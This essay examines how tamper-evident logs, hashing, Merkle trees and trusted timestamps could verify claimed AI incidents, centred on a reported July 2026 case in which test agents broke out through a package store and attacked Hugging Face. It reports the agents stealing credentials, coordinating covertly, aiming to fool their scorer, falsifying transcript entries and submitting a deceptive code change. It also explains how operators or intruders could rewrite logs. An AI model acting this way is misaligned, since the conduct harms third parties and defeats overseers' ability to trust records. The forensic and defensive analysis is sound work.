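# Tamper-evident logs and hardware attestation as evidence about claimed AI incidents

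## What is claimed and what records could show

A claimed AI incident is a public assertion, true or false, that an artificial intelligence (AI) system escaped from its developer, was stolen, or acted without authorisation. A government, a company or a critic can make such a claim, and a company can deny one, long before any outsider has examined the computer records that would confirm or refute it. Those records include logs of what the system did, logs of data crossing a network, signed reports from hardware, and the files of any organisation that the system or its data reached. Two techniques make such records harder to fake: tamper-evident logs, in which later changes or deletions leave a detectable trace, and hardware attestation, in which a machine produces a signed statement about the software loaded on it.

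Such claims already affect major decisions. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that systems built on two of its models were behind a breach at Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). By 23 July two members of the US House of Representatives had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to take emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) lists a "loss-of-control event" among the triggers, so someone would have to establish that a developer had lost control.

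On 2 December Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, noted that only the president can declare one, but that Sanders would have a Senate majority behind him when he tried again in January. *No, Senator Sanders, There's Not an AI National Emergency*, a reply from the libertarian Cato Institute, warned of a "boy who cried wolf" moment if a real emergency came later. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, had already argued in October that fear of AI catastrophe risks making emergency powers normal before any emergency has occurred. A claim that a particular system had escaped control would create more pressure for action than a claim about AI in general, and it could also be checked.

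Governments may act on a claimed incident before anyone has verified it. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, describes the US government using export-control law to take a commercially deployed model from the AI company Anthropic offline. The government acted on a claim that someone had jailbroken the model (bypassed its safeguards). According to the firm, customers received no notice and there was no formal process.

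A company's denial of an incident deserves the same suspicion. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) observes that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next failure. That gives a company a reason to say little. A company can also deny an incident in good faith and be wrong. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic did not detect until late September. If a reporter had asked in August whether any Anthropic model had contacted the police, an honest spokesman would have wrongly said no.

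### What "escaped" can mean

A trained AI model consists of model weights, usually many billions of numbers set by training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so evidence of theft has to come from records of the copying or from the model turning up somewhere else.

An agent is a model run in a loop with tools that let it take actions. The model writes a command, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. A transcript is the record of one run, including the instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results. Many transcripts contain a chain of thought, the working-out that a model writes before it answers or acts. Investigators value it as a clue to what the model was trying to do, but it is also text the model generated, and it may not match what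 actually produced the action.

"Escape" can therefore refer to two different events. Someone, possibly the agent itself, may copy the weights to hardware outside the developer's control, where the developer cannot switch that copy off. Or an agent may reach beyond its sandbox, the closed environment in which a developer tests it, and send commands to computers elsewhere while its weights stay on the developer's servers. An agent can break into another company this second way, and stopping the server then stops the agent, but not necessarily any program it has left behind. Public statements rarely distinguish the two events. For example, Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, wrote of a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails", in a post that Hiru News quoted.

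The incidents of summer 2026 were of different kinds. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, a trade-press comparison of the disclosures, attributes only the OpenAI case to models exploiting an unknown software flaw to get out of a constrained environment. At Anthropic, a misconfiguration had left test machines connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its model Claude reached outside systems; it said that Claude had not copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, downloaded the answers to its test, which happened to be on one of the few sites it was permitted to access. The UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in an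 environment where it had deliberately enabled internet access, and said that no model had left its sandbox. Most of this information comes only from the organisations that ran the tests, which is a reason to want records that could be used to check it.

Definitions of "loss of control" differ by about as much. The Kill Switch Act, as Hiru News reports its text, defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a model carries out a risky action its developer did not intend. Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts the much narrower definition of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which systems operate outside anyone's control. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) requires that the AI evade its creators' control and acquire resources autonomously. Hoefer describes a case in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The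 practice copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it instead. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. This might count under the bill, if filing a bogus visa application is a risky action, but it falls far short of the other two definitions. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, so at present that decision depends largely on which definition is used.

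### Breaking the claim into parts

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that a claim can be checked only if it has a stated policy, the actions and period it covers, obtainable records with named writers, and a rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" meets none of these requirements, and "the AI escaped" comes little closer. A more checkable claim, invented here as an example, is that "between 1 and 14 March a complete copy of the weights of model M passed from the company's storage to an address outside its network." It specifies dates, an object and a boundary, so an investigator can name the logs in which the event should appear.

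Most public claims of escape or independent action combine some of the five statements in the table. US guidance to developers on record-keeping already covers most of the relevant records. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises October 2026 advice from three federal agencies to preserve weights, sandbox and network logs, tool calls (including those the controls rejected) and reasoning traces.

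| Part of the claim | Records that bear on it | Who usually writes them | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights left | Access logs for the storage that holds the weights; network logs of egress (data leaving the network); transcripts of agents that could reach the storage | The developer or its cloud provider | Copies on physical media; transfers by a route nobody logs |
| The copy ran elsewhere | Hardware reports on loaded software and chip location; data-centre access logs; counterparty records from people who dealt with the copy | Chip makers' hardware, data-centre operators, outsiders | Machines whose owner provides no reports |
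| A system took an unauthorised action | Transcripts; sandbox and network logs; the written limits of the task; counterparty records | The developer, and the organisation on the receiving end | Actions outside the logged path; limits that nobody wrote down |
| No human told it to | Full transcripts, with everything the agent read; access logs showing who started the run and who could send it messages | The developer or whoever operated the agent | Instructions that arrived by an unrecorded channel |
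| The record was altered | Hashes published earlier; copies in other hands; access logs for the log store | The developer, outside witnesses, counterparties | Changes made before anyone took a hash or a copy |

A counterparty record is a record of the same event held by another party involved, such as the company that an agent broke into.

The statements are partly independent. A company may lose a copy of its weights that nobody ever runs. If investigators find a secret model running on a stranger's machines, they know that the weights left, even if the network logs contain nothing. Anyone may download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, so the claim that a copy "left" has no significance. Whether and where a copy is running matters a good deal to a government that wants to stop it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that US officials could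 not swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped system, partly because it would be hard to locate physically.

The claim that "no human told it to" is the hardest to establish. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, calls an action "uninstructed" only if neither the agent's operator nor any adversarial source directed it. If an outsider plants text on a web page and an agent later reads and obeys it (prompt injection), the agencies treat the agent's resulting actions as instructed. Whether an intrusion counts as an AI acting alone or an ordinary attack by a person can therefore depend on one line in a document that the agent opened an hour earlier. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) accordingly calls for storing the agent's full context, meaning all the text available to the model, in tamper-proof form.

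A company's denial is easier to refute than to support. One authentic record of an agent inside another company's systems is enough to refute the statement "our agents never left the sandbox". To support that statement, the company has to show that its records would have caught any departure. Zhao proves a version of this for claims that an agent always followed a policy. A company facing a false alarm therefore has the harder task, since it must prove that something did not happen. Zhao also provides for a third verdict, "undecidable", under which the auditor names the missing record. An honest investigation of a claimed AI incident will often have to end with that verdict.

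### Four questions to ask of any record

If an investigator obtains a transcript or log, its value as evidence depends on four separate questions: whether it is unchanged, whether it is complete, whether it was true when written, and who made it.

Cryptography deals mainly with whether the record is unchanged. Its basic tool is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, always the same string for the same file. Under the widely used SHA-256, the word "hello" gives a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba5fb0a30e, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db32271fe25. The two strings have no visible relation, although the inputs differ by one letter, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one. A company that publishes the hash of a transcript today therefore commits to its content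 without revealing it, and anyone who later receives the transcript can hash it again and compare. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) sketches such a check for a dispute over whether a human approved an action before an agent carried it out. The check can detect changes only to what someone captured and hashed before the tampering.

A digital signature also links a file to a signer. The signer has two mathematically related keys: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Software computes the signature from the private key and the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the matching private key produced the signature and that the file has not changed since it was signed. This is some evidence of who made the record, but it identifies only the key, and an intruder or an agent with access to the private key can also produce valid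 signatures.

Completeness is separate from integrity, though people often conflate the two. *Soei* (2026), a record-keeping design for AI software engineering, has a single test for whether a record is "complete and untampered". Zhao shows why one test is not enough, using a hypothetical firm whose agent sends emails. The agent's log is signed, every entry verifies, and it contains three external emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which the agent does not control, recorded four. This could happen without anyone editing the log, because an event that was never logged does not break any hashes. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. Hash-chaining the log (putting into each entry a hash of the one before) exposed none of them, while a separate log outside that software exposed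 all 28.

The fabrications in that experiment also bear on whether a record is true, because a false entry hashes and verifies exactly like a true one. An entry can also be false without anyone lying. ComplexDiscovery reports that Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation and kept reasoning from that premise even when the evidence indicated that they had reached real systems. A transcript of such a run could be intact, complete and correctly signed, and its chain of thought would still describe a real company's computers as a simulation. The transcript would be good evidence of what the model wrote but worthless as evidence of whether the model was in a simulation.

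Authorship matters because so many of these records come from the party under suspicion. In Zhao's example, the fourth email cannot be attributed to the agent because a person may have been using the same account. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security vendor's co-founder, advises organisations to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and rely on the log of the system that received its actions. The author has a product to sell, but the advice agrees with Zhao's argument for a second, independent writer. However, counterparties often do not know they have anything worth keeping. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact about its three incidents had noticed the activity. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June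 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* reports that the agency concerned, Services Australia, received no notice until 10 September. An agency that deleted its access logs after 60 days would by then have had no record of the access to compare with OpenAI's version.

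## The July 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face intrusion and its records

Unlike Services Australia, Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion, and it was already investigating when OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. The two companies therefore gathered records of the event separately, and outsiders later examined some of OpenAI's records. This makes the case a good test of what such records can establish.

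In early July OpenAI was testing two models, an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran for them. Some of the tasks appear to have been impossible, since 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, and they used its folder names to leave messages for one another. They collected Hugging Face access tokens that users had left exposed online. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets between 11 and 13 July. The agents' "escape" consisted of sending commands to other people's computers,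 and OpenAI reports no copy of the models' weights leaving its servers.

### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted tools first detected the attack, and the company had brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. It described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", a phrase that Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeated four days later.

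That description turned out to be right, but Hugging Face could not have proved all of it from its own servers. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary for security staff, argues that the operator's speed and autonomy were new, whether it was a human or a model, but its moves were not. A defender can measure speed, but needs evidence from the operator's end of the connection to establish whether a person was giving the orders.

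On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. If OpenAI had denied involvement that day, the denial would have been sincere but false. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw no connection with Hugging Face.

The link between OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion emerged on 20 July. Agents had been storing files in an account at an outside storage company, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1". OpenAI's responders had preserved those files, found Hugging Face credentials among them, and told Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in, and that the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization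 1 account had appeared in its investigation. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

The shared credentials are weaker evidence than the hostname and the storage account. Agents had found 14 Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset, where any other attacker could have found them too, and OpenAI does not specify whether the two replaced credentials came from that dataset or from inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI writes only that the match made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident. A forger who wanted to frame OpenAI could have added the hostname and the storage account to Hugging Face's logs, but would also have needed to arrange matching traces at OpenAI.

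The two companies didn't need cryptography to match their records, because each had kept its own and was willing to tell the other what was in them. People outside the companies mostly have to take their word for the match, though OpenAI had little reason to invent evidence of its own fault. There is also public evidence for one part of the story from a third company. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about the field, noted that JFrog, which makes Artifactory, had published release notes listing eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

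OpenAI could have learned of the problem much earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Artifactory failed under the load on 4 July. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, and OpenAI replaced the installation and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board at the time. Hugging Face had a similar problem over a shorter period. Several of its security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody put them together, according to *Hugging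 Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own report by the IT firm noze. Better-protected logs would not have helped in either case, because the entries were genuine and available but people misjudged them.

### What each company had kept

Hugging Face published its technical timeline on 27 July. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, dating from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. According to the timeline's summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents launched the attack from a sandbox they had taken over, which belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Hugging Face recovered the actions by retrieving some of the agents' logs from that sandbox while shutting the intruder out, then matching them to logs from its own platform.

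The victim held a partial copy of the attacker's record that OpenAI could not have edited. The agents could have edited it because they had full control of the sandbox, so its match with the platform logs is important evidence that they did not. However, by 12 July the agents also had administrator-level access to parts of that platform.

Much of the evidence was also hard to read. The agents had compressed and scrambled their traffic, and a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after working out the key. noze reports that the commercial AI models Hugging Face first used for the analysis treated examining an exploit as if it were launching one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines.

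Some of Hugging Face's most useful records helped establish what the agents had not done. Network flow logs, which record how much data moved between which machines, ruled out bulk extraction from an internal database that the agents had read. The company's published software images still matched their expected hashes, so the agents had not swapped them for altered ones. Both checks worked because the flow logs and expected hashes already existed when the questions arose.

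OpenAI's responders had to decide what to keep while trying to stop the agents. On 5 July they took the compromised Artifactory offline and preserved its storage before replacing it. The outside investigators later saw only one transcript from before the replacement, and OpenAI attested to them that the replacement had erased all the messages on the earlier board. The accounts of preservation and erasure can both be true if the old storage still exists and the investigators never received it.

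Later in the month the responders saved the Organization 1 files, which produced the link to Hugging Face. They also wiped the compromised machines, reinstalled the software, and began rebuilding the affected cluster, its database and its storage. OpenAI's report mentions no forensic copies of those machines, though responders may well have made them. Its table of events also records that at 17:11 UTC on 19 July somebody, whom it does not identify, performed a cleanup and deleted computing resources that agents had created. OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs 26 minutes later.

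The two companies' chronologies agree on the sequence of events but differ on some of the times. In Hugging Face's timeline, as noze summarises it, the agents were running commands with full privileges in the Modal customer's sandbox from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI puts the first code execution there at 08:30 and the first confirmed full privileges at 11:34. Perhaps OpenAI applied a stricter standard for "confirmed", or the two companies logged different runs. The gap does not affect who attacked whom, but several hours might have mattered if the dispute had been over whether OpenAI could have intervened in time.

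### What the outside investigators received

On 26 August three researchers published the only detailed outside account of the agents' behaviour, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

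They worked mainly from a copy of the part of Artifactory that had served as the main message board and from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. The copy contained over 70,000 messages and files once they had reassembled the pieces. From this data they concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI chose the data. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. A set selected this way tends to confirm the steps people already know about. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address on the third visit. With the fuller set, the investigators corrected some errors. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE"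 in the messages meant a stage of a project, but it was the name of an agent.

The investigators also checked whether their set of transcripts was complete by drawing 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts they held covered a bit over 90% of that activity. Checking one record against another is sensible, but both records came from OpenAI, and the test cannot detect agents that communicated only by other means. Agents did pass some files through outside services and Hugging Face datasets, though the investigators think this was a small minority of the traffic.

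The transcripts also changed the account of what the agents wanted. Hugging Face had inferred from its side that "the agent" wanted to steal the solutions to the test, and OpenAI's report describes the attack in much the same way. Wijk and colleagues found hundreds of agents and concluded that their main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% were primarily interested in the scorer, and roughly 30% wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. Hugging Face's logs could not have shown which motive an agent had, since it would download the same files for either reason.

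However, an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did that sorting, and the investigators did not have time to check it in detail. They had far too much text to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to the model, which also powered about 5% of the agents involved. Its cyber safeguards interfered until OpenAI switched them off for the investigators. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, and the write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not notice the model lying, but they say they might have missed it.

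### How far the transcripts could be trusted

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified tool-call entries, which showed one command when the agent had run another. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search missed at least one case they knew about.

The agents said they did this because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check. In the cases that the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning was always about deceiving that scorer and never about deceiving people. The agents also showed little interest in altering their chains of thought, so the transcripts that contain the false entries often also contain open discussion of how to produce them.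 Investigators cannot count on finding such discussion when a system is trying to mislead them.

OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. But Wijk and colleagues write that agents altered outputs in the actual transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI's graders and monitors read something other than those transcripts, or if OpenAI does not count every false entry as having "affected" the logs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming it was outside their remit, so nobody has publicly resolved the discrepancy.

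Other defects had ordinary causes. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because OpenAI's test containers sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased the recent record. An unknown share of the transcripts ended early. The transcripts also gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not feasibly recover with the time and computing available. The investigators built a method for estimating these times and checked it against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. Their detailed chronology relies on those estimates.

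A more serious weakness of the message-board data is that agents had enough access that they could plausibly have deleted or rewritten messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. OpenAI reports that on the morning of 13 July agents stole the key that signed Artifactory's administrator credentials, and that on 19 July agents regained administrator access and broke into the underlying machines. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. They consider material alteration unlikely, partly because the agents had little need for it, but they could not rule it out, and they had no transcripts from the days when it would have been easiest.

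### Who set the terms

They had no such transcripts because OpenAI had defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. The company said it chose these dates because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June and the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Those limits are reasonable for a study of the attack, but they leave out the message boards that agents had been using during training since May. They also leave out the week between the attack and the copying of the board, the most important week for the integrity of the evidence.

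The agreement covered seven questions. Six resembled ones that METR had published in advance as suitable for such an inquiry, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise or the quality of the company's own investigation. The investigators could not query the research model that had done most of the damage or search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could ask for more data and received it several times.

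OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited verbatim quotations from the chains of thought to thirty, while the private version had more than a hundred. In return, the investigators could state at the top whether they thought important information was missing. They wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

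The investigators' most damaging admission, made in a footnote, is that they knew their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive findings. A sceptic can fairly answer that readers cannot know which sentences would have been harsher. The investigators deserve credit for disclosing the pressure, but it remains a reason to discount the report's tone more than its counts and quotations.

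METR and Redwood say the exercise sets "an excellent precedent". OpenAI let outsiders into a live investigation, invited them back twice and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts it could have withheld, which made the report much better. Critics also raised two complaints that the exercise was never meant to address. In late July noze listed independent forensic confirmation as still missing, since Hugging Face's timeline came from one of the parties. The METR and Redwood report did not supply it, because it relied on the two companies' timelines for technical details of the attack on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did engage the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but as an expert assisting its lawyers. Schneier asked why OpenAI was not facing charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. OpenAI would not have chosen the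 dates in a criminal case. Schneier also remarked that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis.

The arrangement seems to me worth repeating, with a wider window, for studying what agents did and why. It would be a poor precedent for deciding whether a company had told the truth about an incident, because the company would be selecting the evidence against itself.

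### What a tamper-evident log would have changed

If OpenAI had sent a hash of every board message and transcript entry to an outside party within minutes of its creation, there would be much less doubt about deleted messages. Investigators could check the copy made on 20 July against those hashes, which an agent with administrator rights over Artifactory could not have changed. The hashes' arrival times would also have established the order of events to within minutes, without estimates based on 20 known tool calls.

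With a tamper-evident log, the investigators could check OpenAI's assurance that it had not redacted the transcripts. They could also count the runs in the period and ask about any they had not received. The log would help less with the container resets. If an entry had reached the log before a reset wiped the original, its hash would show that something was missing, but recovering the text would require a second copy of the transcript, stored where the reset could not reach it.

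The log would have done nothing about the choice of dates, the redactions or the unreliable AI analysts, and it would not have captured messages that agents exchanged through unlogged services. It also would not have exposed the 96 falsified transcripts, because their entries were already false when the system wrote them. As in the experiment by Dai and colleagues, detecting false entries requires a separate record, in this case of what the computer actually ran. Hugging Face's server logs could provide that record for commands that reached its servers, but for commands that stayed inside OpenAI's test environment, it would have to come from a part of OpenAI's own system that the agents could not control.

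## How hashing makes changes to a log visible

The outside investigators could not rule out that agents had altered OpenAI's message board before the company copied it. Storing a hash beside each message would not have removed that doubt, because an intruder could delete a message and its hash together, leaving nothing to compare. Log designers therefore compute each new hash from the new entry and the previous hash.

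### Chaining the entries

Let e_i be entry number i, H a hash function such as SHA-256, and || the joining of two pieces of data end to end. The log stores with each entry the value h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i), and h_0 is some agreed starting value. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, a proposal for logging what AI agents do, uses 32 zero bytes. Four entries from an invented agent run would look like this:

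```
e1  09:00  run starts                       h1 = H(h0 || e1)
e2  09:02  agent contacts outside server    h2 = H(h1 || e2)
e3  09:05  agent uploads a file             h3 = H(h2 || e3)
e4  09:10  run ends                         h4 = H(h3 || e4)
```

Suppose the operator (the company running the agent) later changes e2 to "agent reads a local file". Anyone who recomputes h2 now gets a value that differs from the stored one. The operator can store the new value instead, but then h3 no longer matches, because it depends on the old h2. Replacing h3 causes the same mismatch at h4. Once the operator has replaced all three hashes, the log is consistent again, and only someone who saved one of the replaced hashes beforehand can detect the change. A copy of the old h4, which is 32 bytes, is enough to expose a change to any of the four entries, and a copy of the last hash would do the same for a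 log of a million entries.

Rewriting is also quick. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes another format, estimates that a computer needs about 0.11 milliseconds to put a record into standard form and hash it. At that rate, an operator could rebuild a chain of a million entries in two minutes. Signing each record would raise the time to about half an hour, but it would not stop an operator that holds the signing key.

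The operator can also cut off the end of the log. If it deletes e3 and e4, the two remaining entries still pass every check, because nothing in them depends on what came later. *Disclosure Evidence* (2026), a draft on recording access to data, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), notes that detecting such a cut requires "a quantity from outside that file".

Sharif's format ends each session with a closing record that contains the number of records and a hash of all the earlier hashes. A log without this record looks suspicious, but the agent may simply have crashed. Sharif recommends that monitoring software add an artificial closing record, marked as crash recovery, to sessions that stop without one. The software would also add this record to a log that someone had deliberately cut short. Some of OpenAI's July transcripts ended early, so a missing ending there would have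 been weak evidence of tampering.

### Destroying old keys

An intruder who takes over the logging machine can usually do anything the machine could, including sign new records. *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs*, by Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee (1997), proposed a way to protect at least the entries made before the break-in. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey (1999), described a related scheme.

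In simplified form, the logger starts with a secret key k_1, and a trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy. The logger uses k_1 to compute a tag for the first entry, and nobody can produce that tag without the key. It then computes k_2 = H(k_1), erases k_1, uses k_2 for the second entry, and so on. Nobody knows a practical way to run the hash function backwards, so an intruder who breaks in at entry 1,000 and finds k_1000 cannot recover k_999 or any earlier key. The intruder can forge entry 1,000 and everything after it, but cannot make valid tags for altered versions of the first 999 entries. The trusted machine can derive every key from k_1 and check all the tags.

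If Artifactory had tagged its messages this way, the agents that broke into its underlying machines on 19 July could not have rewritten messages from the previous week's attack without detection, unless they had obtained its keys earlier. They could still have forged messages dated after the break-in and deleted older ones. Deleting messages from the middle of the log would leave a detectable gap, because the tags that follow come from later keys, but deleting everything after a certain point would look as if the logger had stopped.

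An erased key may survive in backups, and OpenAI's test containers sometimes reset to an earlier state, which would restore the key if the logger ran inside them. The scheme also gives no protection against whoever holds k_1. If the developer holds it, the tags are useful evidence that an AI or a hacker did not alter the older entries, but they don't rule out changes by the developer.

### Trees and short proofs

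A chain is inconvenient for an outsider who wants to check one entry. To connect e1 to h4, the outsider needs e2, e3 and e4, or at least hashes that stand in for them. For a log of a billion entries, that could mean gigabytes of data. With a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, the outsider needs far less.

The logger first hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one hash remains. With eight entries, where a1 is the hash of e1, N12 is the hash of a1 and a2 joined together, and so on up to the root R8, the tree looks like this:

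```
                     R8
              /              \
          N1-4                N5-8
         /    \              /    \
      N12      N34        N56      N78
      / \      / \        / \      / \
    a1   a2  a3   a4    a5   a6  a7   a8
```

Suppose an investigator already has R8 and receives a copy of e3. To show that e3 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: a4, N12 and N5-8. The investigator hashes e3 to get a3, combines a3 with a4 to get N34, combines N12 with N34 to get N1-4, and combines N1-4 with N5-8. If the result equals R8, e3 was the third entry in the log when the operator computed R8. The three supplied hashes are called an inclusion proof, and they reveal nothing readable about the other seven entries.

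A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the investigator saved R6, the root when the log had six entries. R6 is the hash of N1-4 and N56 joined together. For the eight-entry log, the operator supplies N1-4, N56 and N78. The investigator first combines N1-4 with N56 and checks that the result is R6. Next, the investigator combines N56 with N78 to get N5-8, then N1-4 with N5-8, and checks that the result is R8. The same N1-4 and N56 produced both roots, so the first six entries cannot have changed. If the operator had altered e3, N1-4 would be different and the first check would fail.

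Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. In a log of 2^30 entries, about 1.07 billion, a proof needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach adapted Merkle trees to growing logs in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), calling their design a history tree. For a log of 80 million events, proving that a randomly chosen event was in a hash chain might take 800 megabytes, while their prototype needed 3 kilobytes. They stressed that such a log is tamper-evident only if somebody asks for the proofs. If nobody outside has kept an old root, an operator can rewrite a Merkle tree as easily as a chain. Outsiders who keep old roots are called witnesses and are covered in a separate section.

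The main benefit in investigating a claimed incident is that investigators can choose which entries to see. If OpenAI had already committed to a tree of all its transcripts, the investigators could have picked entry numbers at random instead of starting from OpenAI's selection, and OpenAI could not have substituted a milder transcript without the proof failing.

These proofs cannot easily support a denial. If a log is ordered by time, the logger can show that no entry mentions an outside server only by letting someone read every entry. If the logger sorts the entries by hash instead, it can prove that a particular document is absent by showing the two neighbouring entries between which the document's hash would fall. This could help a company facing a forged transcript, but it would prove only that the company never logged the transcript.

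### Timestamps, numbers and signs of life

The times in a log usually come from the operator's own clock, which the operator can set. A trusted timestamp comes from an outside service. Under the internet standard RFC 3161, the logger sends the service a hash, and the service adds the time, signs the hash and time together, and returns them without seeing the entry. Since h4 depends on all four entries in the chain above, one timestamp on h4 shows that all four existed by that time.

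The timestamp proves that the entries existed by a certain time, but not when the events happened. An operator could spend an hour editing an entry before having it stamped, so a shorter delay before stamping leaves less opportunity to tamper. Emirdag's proposal requires the outside holder of the log to reject any record that arrives more than 300 seconds after its stated capture time. The operator also supplies the capture time, but the operator cannot pass off a record submitted in August as one captured in July.

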